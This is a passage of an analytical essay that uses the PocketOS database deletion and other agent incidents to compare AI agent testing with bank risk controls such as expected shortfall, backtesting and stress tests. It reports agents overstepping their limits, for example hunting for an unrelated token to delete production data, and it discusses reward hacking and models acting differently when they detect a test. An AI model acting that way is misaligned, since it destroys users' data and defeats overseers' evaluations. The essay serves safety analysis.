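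Railway had tests too. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't be possible and added, "We have evals for this." He didn't say which tests he meant. Abdelwahab describes tests that continuously check Railway's own AI assistant, which holds destructive operations for the user to review. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to an older interface instead of going through that assistant. The older interface deleted volumes immediately, and the tests Abdelwahab describes could have passed every day without covering it.

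### Did training teach the shortcut?

No public evidence traces any of these deletions to training on expected reward, but such training could produce one. For example, a developer might train an agent on simulated computers that the training program erases after each episode, and give it 1 point when its code passes a set of checks. Sometimes a broken configuration blocks the task, and the quickest fix is to delete something and start again. The deletion destroys nothing of value and helps the agent earn the point, so training makes it more likely.

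This agent is like the delivery robot on a test track without trains. Its training environment contains no live data, and its reward includes no penalty for losing it. Even if the developer added both, the training program could still remove most of the penalty by normalising rewards within a group of attempts.

Developers publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to check how closely this resembles real training. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reports testing for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. These tests cover learned shortcuts in general and are not evidence that one caused the deletion at PocketOS.

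Plain mistakes explain most of the reports at least as well as learned shortcuts do. In July the agent apparently misunderstood what a command would empty, in September it mistook links for folders, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 "makes an honest mistake." A model trained only to imitate programmers could make all of these errors, because programmers make them too. The PocketOS case is a better candidate for a learned shortcut because, if Crane's account is right, the agent intended to delete a volume and looked for the means to do it.

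The agent might have knowingly risked production data to finish sooner, though nothing in the published record shows that it estimated the data's value. Suppose that asking Crane would have taken ten minutes, and that a wrong guess created 1,000 hours of work for PocketOS and its customers. Guessing would then save time on average only if it went wrong less than once in 6,000 times. An agent that had learned to finish quickly, and would do none of that extra work itself, would guess even when the risk was much higher. But if this agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, it didn't knowingly accept the loss of production data.

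This kind of data loss may also have been too rare in training. Even if a developer included realistic databases and a full penalty for losing data, the agent might encounter shared volumes too rarely to learn about them. To an outside observer, this would look the same as training with no shared volumes.

Developers' internal evidence could largely settle whether training contributed to these deletions. Developers could check their training logs for how often agents deleted data without permission and what reward those episodes received. If those episodes scored at least as well as the others, training did not discourage the deletions. Developers could also run the same obstacle tests on versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. More destructive shortcuts in the later version would suggest that training contributed, while fewer would be evidence against that. The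 most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model in the same way except for the penalty for destructive actions.

### How much was due to permissions and backups

Several ordinary precautions would have made the agent's request harmless, whatever caused it. A token limited to managing web addresses couldn't have deleted a volume. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API didn't. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, so PocketOS would now have 48 hours to cancel the deletion.

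The size of a loss can depend more on these precautions than on the agent. Baude's files were restored from Dropbox, but the developer in September had no remote backup and lost the project's files and history. The outcomes are therefore weak evidence of which agent made the worse mistake.

Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in 1 session out of 10,000, 1 in 10 of those mistakes reaches live data, and 1 in 10 users has no working backup. If these are independent, the agent causes a permanent loss in one session per million. But users who give an agent access to a live database may well be the ones without working backups. If every user whose live data was damaged lacked a backup, permanent losses would be ten times as common.

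Will Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these catastrophic failures "aren't really agent failures" but "tool failures." He wrote the article for Prisma, which makes the database tool in the July case, as part of a series about one of the company's products. His argument still has some force, because people should be able to delegate database work without understanding every hidden default. Crane also wants enforcement built into tokens and interfaces, since written instructions to a model are only advisory. Limits on an agent's permissions resemble the limits banks put on the size of a trader's positions.

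The tools were only partly to blame, though. A human contractor who found Crane's token would probably have asked before deleting anything. The agent's search for a token also undermines the advice to give agents only the access they need, because Crane hadn't knowingly given this one the power to delete volumes. Better permissions reduce the damage when an agent oversteps, but the lack of them doesn't explain why this one did.

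Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would address both problems, if the person reads the request. One commenter on Tom's Hardware's article wrote that many users now set their agents to confirm everything automatically. Confirmation helps only if the agent can't supply it, so Crane suggests approval through a separate channel, such as a text message.

### Incidents without a count of sessions

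*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. Cyera recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data.

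Calculating a rate from these numbers would require knowing how many agent sessions companies ran. The 65 deletions would amount to one per 1.5 million sessions if companies ran 100 million in that period, or one per 154 million if they ran 10 billion. The 65 is also uncertain. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about lost data, and if only 1 deletion in 100 became public, the true rate would be 100 times as high. The count could also be too high, since someone who relied on the first Swedish headlines would have included a case that the broadcaster attributes to people.

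Reports of deletions can increase without agents becoming more dangerous, because the number of sessions may also be growing. If sessions grow tenfold in a year and deletions fivefold, the risk per session falls by half.

Developers are better placed to work out a rate. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 deletions extremely rare, and it could support this by publishing how many sessions ran with full access. The total for all sessions would be misleading, because most users presumably kept the sandbox on. Waymo's total for construction zones had the same problem. The most useful denominator would be the number of sessions in which an agent could delete something valuable and met an obstacle that could lead it to do so.

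### Is overstepping rare?

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with safeguards switched off. That is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The interval assumes independent runs and would be wider if many of them repeated the same task.

Customers normally have the safeguards on, so the 8.2% figure doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. An unsanctioned action can also be much less serious than deleting a database. But at that rate, 35 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. A developer whose models behaved this way in testing couldn't say that the sample was too small to reveal the problem.

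The disaster may therefore be rare even though the behaviour that leads to it is fairly common. Agents may often go beyond their instructions without doing harm, for example by deleting a temporary file that nobody wanted, and users may never notice or may even be pleased. The same behaviour is disastrous when the file is a company's database and the backups are missing. Cyera recorded actual damage in only 137 of the 344 company cases, which is loosely consistent with this explanation, although public reports probably leave out most of the harmless cases.

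If overstepping is this common, developers can study it without waiting for another incident like the one at PocketOS. If a new penalty in training cut unsanctioned actions from 8% of runs to 4%, a developer would need about 430 runs with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with 95% confidence. Detecting the same halving in an event that happens once in a million sessions would take about 37 million sessions with each version.

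## What financial risk controls offer the testing of AI systems

A bank that trades shares, currencies and bonds has much the same problem as the developer of a coding agent, in that most days are ordinary but a few rare ones can be ruinous. Supervisors therefore make banks hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risks they take. The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on common standards, has spent three decades revising how banks measure those risks. Its largest revisions followed the 2008 financial crisis, when banks lost far more than their models had allowed for.

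### The same value at risk, ten times the loss

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. If a bank's 99% VaR for one day is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on only 1 day in 100. The figure gives no hint of how much more. Suppose two portfolios each face 1,000 equally likely days:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 10 worst days | $2 million | $20 million |
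| Loss on each of the next 15 days | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% VaR | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $2 million | $20 million |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |

Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst days, distinguishes the two portfolios, but VaR does not. A trader whose bosses watch only VaR has a reason to prefer B. The trader can sell insurance against crashes that come on the 10 worst days and collect premiums on all the others without raising VaR.

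The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that the old VaR rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". It proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, and the Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change. If losses follow a bell curve, 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, so the change hardly affects the figure for an ordinary portfolio. In the table, A and B both have a 99% VaR of $1 million, but their 97.5% expected shortfall is $1.4 million for A and $8.6 million for B.

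Banks worried that the new measure would be unstable. *VAR replacement may be too volatile, banks warn* reports this concern from Gary Dunn, a risk specialist at Morgan Stanley, and an 80% jump in the measure for one portfolio in an early impact study. Some instability is hard to avoid because the measure depends on the worst 2.5% of trading days, which is only about six days a year.

An AI developer could similarly report the average harm in the worst 1% of test runs instead of the share of runs that pass. Two coding agents might each cause more than an hour of repair work in 1% of sessions, but those repairs might average 2 hours for one agent and 20 for the other. A benchmark that only counts failures would score them the same.

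Banks can add up their losses because all of them are measured in money. Developers can measure both a deleted database and a broken website in repair hours, but not an injury or a leaked medical record. Expected shortfall, like the manipulation-proof measure, also misses any disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### Counting the days that went wrong

Supervisors check a bank's VaR by backtesting, which compares each day's forecast with that day's result. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year. The scheme dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and supervisors still sort banks into three zones named after the colours of a traffic light.

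A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier on its capital requirement rises from 1.5 to between 1.70 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

Suppose a bank's losses really exceed its forecast on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in a year is

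C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k from 0 to 4, this gives 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. They add up to 43.9%, so the faulty model has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the same figure, and its other probabilities fill in the rest of this table:

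| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A stricter test would penalize more banks with accurate models. If the green zone ended at two exceptions, the model with the 2% rate would pass only 12% of the time, but 46% of accurate models would fail. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off kept both error rates low.

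More data would help. With 1,000 days of data, the rule that sets the amber zone would put the green limit at 14 exceptions, and the model with the 2% rate would pass only about 10% of the time. A bank needs four years to collect that much data, but a developer can run 1,000 tests of an agent in an afternoon.

To backtest an agent, a developer would have to publish a forecast before release, such as that users will need to undo the agent's work in no more than 1% of sessions, and then count how often they do. Two details of the banking rules are worth copying. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day with missing data as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing the records. Banks also leave fees out of the daily result, because steady fee income can hide a faulty forecast of trading losses. Averaging an agent's mistakes together with its completed tasks can hide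 a faulty forecast of its mistakes in the same way.

But backtesting doesn't measure the size of a loss. Portfolios A and B would average the same number of exceptions, although B's are ten times as large. Supervisors base capital on expected shortfall but still backtest VaR, because expected shortfall is much harder to check against a single day's result. Carver points out in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that this leaves out the tail, even though capturing the tail was the main reason for switching to expected shortfall. An AI developer who backtests a 1% forecast will likewise learn little about a disaster that happens once in a million sessions.

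### Stress tests before 2008

A stress test calculates what a bank would lose in a chosen scenario, such as a collapse in house prices. The result doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is, so stress tests can cover events missing from the data. But someone has to choose the scenario, and before 2008 banks mostly chose mild ones.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) found that scenarios banks called "severe" typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings, and usually much smaller. Some banks replayed past crises, which could not reveal the risks in new products. Many tested one business line at a time. At some banks, staff who lent to households were already cutting back on risky mortgages while traders stayed optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A test of the whole bank would have brought the two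 groups together.

Before the financial crisis, boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible. *Stress tests were ignored in lead-up to crisis, Basel risk head says* reports that Klaas Knot, who led the Basel Committee's work on stress testing, made the same complaint. The Committee has since told banks to test more severe scenarios across the whole firm. Banks must also calculate expected shortfall as if markets were in the worst 12 months for their portfolio, chosen from a record that includes 2007.

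In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that extreme events have no typical size. He pooled decades of daily prices for 43 share indexes, currencies, commodities and interest rates, and measured each move in units of the average move. Falls of more than 5 units averaged 6.7, falls of more than 10 averaged 14.7, and the few of more than 20 averaged 39. A bank that survives a test with a fall of 10 units may therefore still fail in the next crisis that exceeds 10.

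AI developers run stress tests when they put an agent under time pressure next to a production database, or drive a simulated car past a school at drop-off. They risk repeating the banks' mistake if they vary only one condition at a time. The loss at PocketOS required a stray token, excessive permissions and an interface that didn't ask for confirmation, any one of which would have been harmless alone. Ten such conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, few enough for a developer to test every one. People outside the testing team, such as the support staff who read users' complaints, may also know of conditions that the testers would dismiss.

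The banking rules also include a default for risks with too few price records to model. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank must cover such a risk with a stress scenario, and if its supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. A developer who can't predict how an agent will use a permission could likewise assume the most damaging use. For example, if an agent has a token that can delete every disk, the developer would assume the loss of every disk, however often the agent succeeds at its tasks.

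In finance, the scenario largely determines the result. Once the tester has assumed a fall in prices, working out what the bank's contracts would pay is mostly arithmetic. But an AI agent may respond differently each time it faces the same scenario, so one safe run is weak evidence of safety. Even after a hundred safe runs, a developer still needs the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could be.

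### Reading positions instead of returns

Foster and Young concluded that inspecting a fund's positions is the only way to tell skilled managers from imitators. A fund that sells put options may report steady income for years, but an inspector who reads the contracts can quickly calculate what the fund would owe in a crash.

Banks must do something similar every day by revaluing the previous evening's positions at today's prices, leaving out new trades and fees. A second check compares the gains and losses in the risk model with those in the trading desk's own valuation system. If the rank correlation between the two series over 250 days is below 0.7, the bank can no longer use its own model for that desk. A low correlation suggests that the model leaves out a risk that affects the desk's profits.

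Inspection can also fail. Before 2008, many banks' computer systems couldn't add up exposures across the firm, so each unit's positions looked manageable and the banks didn't properly examine the total.

An AI agent's success rate corresponds to a trader's returns, and its actions correspond to the trader's positions. Suppose that in 2% of sessions an agent uses a login that nobody gave it for the task, and that 1 in 1,000 of those sessions ends with deleted data. Data is then deleted in 1 in 50,000 sessions overall. A tester who scores the outcomes of 500 sessions has a 99% chance of seeing no deletion, but one who reads the logs of the same sessions should find about ten misused logins.

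Testers can't determine the rate of disasters by counting near misses, as with Waymo's entries into construction zones. A developer may also make the agent look better by training it to avoid the particular near miss that testers count, without making it more careful in general.

An option contract specifies what the seller owes at every level of the index, including levels the index has never reached. The log of an agent's session covers only one situation. The agent's full policy is in its weights, but nobody can yet read them like a contract. However, a developer can rerun an agent from just before a near miss with the details changed, which a bank cannot do with a market. A few hundred reruns would give a rough table of what the agent does in different situations, similar to the payoff table an inspector can work out from an option contract.

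### Limits, capital and deferred pay

A position limit caps how much a trader can hold, however safe the trader thinks the trade is. It works only if the bank measures the position correctly. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had entered fictitious trades that made his enormous positions look hedged.

Permissions are the closest equivalent to trading limits for an AI agent. They limit the damage an agent can do, and they don't require an estimate of how often the agent fails. Kerviel's case shows that a limit also has to hold against someone who tries to get around it, which supports Crane's argument for enforcing limits in tokens and interfaces.

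Capital lets a bank survive a loss but doesn't prevent it. Until 2009, the Committee assumed in its rules that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within 10 days. In the crisis, banks were stuck with positions for much longer. The current rules assign each kind of risk a period of 10 to 120 days for selling or hedging. If daily price changes are independent, a loss over 120 days is about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as large as one over 10 days.

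Backups protect data much as capital protects a bank, but developers can keep them for too short a time. Suppose a company keeps backups for 7 days, and an agent corrupts a table that staff only open at the end of each month. By the time they notice, every backup may contain the corrupted version. The company should therefore base the retention period on how long damage can go unnoticed, not on how long a restoration takes. A bank can also use capital to cover any kind of loss, but a backup can't make a leaked password secret again or undo an injury.

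Staged release limits the number of people exposed while evidence accumulates. After n sessions without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 3/n. If the developer then allows another n sessions, the expected number of failures in them is below

n × 3/n = 3,

whatever n is. A developer who doubles the total at each stage can go from 1,000 sessions to a million in ten stages and keep this limit at three throughout. One who jumps from 1,000 sessions straight to a million has a limit of about 3,000. Besides the usual assumptions of the rule, the calculation requires the developer to notice each failure before starting the next stage.

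Deferred pay is meant to change what a trader wants. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries have made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the bank can cancel it if the profits turn out to be false. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, blames part of the crisis on the older practice of paying bankers bonuses over a short period for risks that take much longer to show. Deferral does not fully solve the problem in finance, since Foster and Young's imitator could still expect a bonus of about $17 million after a ten-year wait.

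Deferring a trader's bonus has no clear equivalent for a trained model. Deferral works because the trader expects the later penalty and acts differently now. Training changes a model's weights according to rewards it has already received, and once training ends, there is no pending reward that a disaster in use could reduce. The developer can retrain the model after a disaster, but that is closer to retraining a trader after a loss than to holding back the bonus.

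A developer could delay the reward during training. After an agent finishes its task, the simulated company could keep running for a month, with customers placing orders and staff restoring old files, and the agent would get its reward only at the end. The reward would then reflect damage that a check on the first day would miss, though only damage that the simulation can produce. Delayed incentives are easier to apply to the developer's own managers, who do anticipate penalties. A company could tie part of their pay to a model's safety record over the years after its release.

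### Estimate the tail or limit the exposure?

Only some of these controls depend on an estimate of rare losses. Statisticians have long disagreed about how well anyone can estimate such losses, if at all.

Extreme value theory relies on the mathematical result that, for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the same family of curves. Moderate losses can therefore help estimate extreme ones, as in the hedging experiment. Pérez Mendoza and Godin acknowledge that the threshold is difficult to choose. If it is too low, the curve may not fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain to fit it to.

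A defender can add that setting a limit also requires an estimate. Whoever caps a trader at $10 million instead of $100 million has judged what could happen, and a rough calculation is easier to criticise than a hunch. For training, the estimate only has to rank a safer policy above a more dangerous one, even if its values are inaccurate.

Taleb's best argument is that small errors about the shape of the tail become huge errors about its cost. Many heavy-tailed losses follow a power law. Suppose that, once a loss has passed $1 million, the chance that it also passes x million is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. The expected cost of losses above $10 million is the chance of such a loss multiplied by its average size, which for a power law is α/(α − 1) times the threshold:

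| Tail exponent α | Chance of passing $10 million | Average loss beyond it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | $15 million | $15,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | $20 million | $200,000 |

A change of 1 in the exponent makes the expected cost 13 times as large. Taleb computed the exponent from more than 40,000 samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1. He also found that in 56 years of S&P 500 prices, a single day accounts for 79% of the kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails. Without that day, the market would have looked much calmer.

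Taleb argues that extreme value theory does not escape this problem, because its curves depend on the same exponent. The shape parameter ξ in Pérez Mendoza and Godin's formula is 1/α. Their program keeps ξ below 0.5, so it can't return a tail as heavy as the one in the table's second row. Their trained hedger did better on extreme paths, but Taleb could object that they simulated those paths. He complains that the theory works better on computers than in the real world.

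Nassim Taleb's remedy is to limit how much can be lost. An investor who keeps 90% of a portfolio in safe government debt and puts 10% in very risky assets can lose at most about 10%, and can know this without estimating the probability of extreme losses. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he went further and said that nobody can measure the risk of such losses predictively.

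Taleb's objection is too strong for some AI failures. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that the riskiest prompt will get a harmful answer. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the error in their forecast is limited, unlike the error in a forecast of market losses. The harm that follows from the answer has no such limit, so Taleb's objection applies in full to forecasts of that harm.

Bank supervisors use both approaches. They let banks estimate the tail where prices are plentiful, and require a stress scenario or the maximum loss where prices are scarce. For securities built from bundles of loans, the Basel Committee proposed to exclude banks' own models because it doubted that the models captured the risk. Forvis Mazars' *U S Reg Capital Framework Basel III the Expanded Risk Based Approach* reports that American regulators found that subjective estimates of severe losses had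 given banks with similar risks quite different capital requirements. Those estimates concerned loans and operations more than trading, but the finding supports Taleb's doubts about how much judgement goes into a tail model.

Whether to limit an AI system before estimating its risk should depend mostly on how much the limit would reduce the system's usefulness. A 48-hour delay on deleting a database causes very little inconvenience and protects the data whether the agent errs once in a thousand sessions or once in a billion, so a developer has no good reason to estimate that rate first. A robotaxi is harder because the only way to be sure it never kills anyone is to keep it parked. Its developer can cap its speed and avoid some roads, but has to estimate the remaining risk to decide whether the service should run.

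### Premiums, identical copies and recognisable tests

Markets pay people to bear crash risk because somebody has to bear it. If one bank stops selling put options, the shareholders who wanted to buy them still face the danger of a crash. Option prices also give outsiders a rough indication of the risk, because they rise when traders become more worried. No comparable market prices the risk that an AI agent will delete a database. But much of that risk can be removed without shifting it to anyone else, as when a hosting company delays deletions, so strict limits are more worthwhile for AI agents than for banks.

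Banks can spread their risk over many different positions, but this protection weakens in a crisis, when prices that usually move separately fall together. The Basel Committee therefore lets banks count only part of the benefit. Suppose a bank has five unrelated classes of risk, each with an expected shortfall of $10 million. If losses follow a bell curve, the total expected shortfall is about $22 million when the classes stay unrelated and $50 million when the losses all come together. The bank must use the average of the two, about $36 million.

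Copies of one model can be much more alike than the positions of one bank. Suppose 50,000 companies use the same agent, permissions limit each company's loss to $10,000, and the agent fails at each company on 1 day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about five companies a day lose a total of $50,000. If the failures all come from one faulty update to a popular tool, the companies lose nothing on most days and $500 million on 1 day in 10,000. The average daily loss is the same. Taleb notes a similar weakness in insurance, where a cap on each claim doesn't cap the total. Besides limits for each agent, a developer therefore needs limits for the whole fleet, such as sending an update to 1% of users first.

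A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Fund managers similarly tidy up their accounts before an inspection, but an inspection doesn't change what a put option pays. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and acts safely in all of those, but takes a destructive action in 10% of the situations it believes are real. Its failure rate is 1% in tests and 10% in use. Running more tests would only estimate the 1% rate more precisely, and making the scenarios more extreme could make them easier to recognise as tests. Reading the logs of real sessions avoids this problem, but any destructive action in those sessions does damage, so the limits have to be in place before the model is used.
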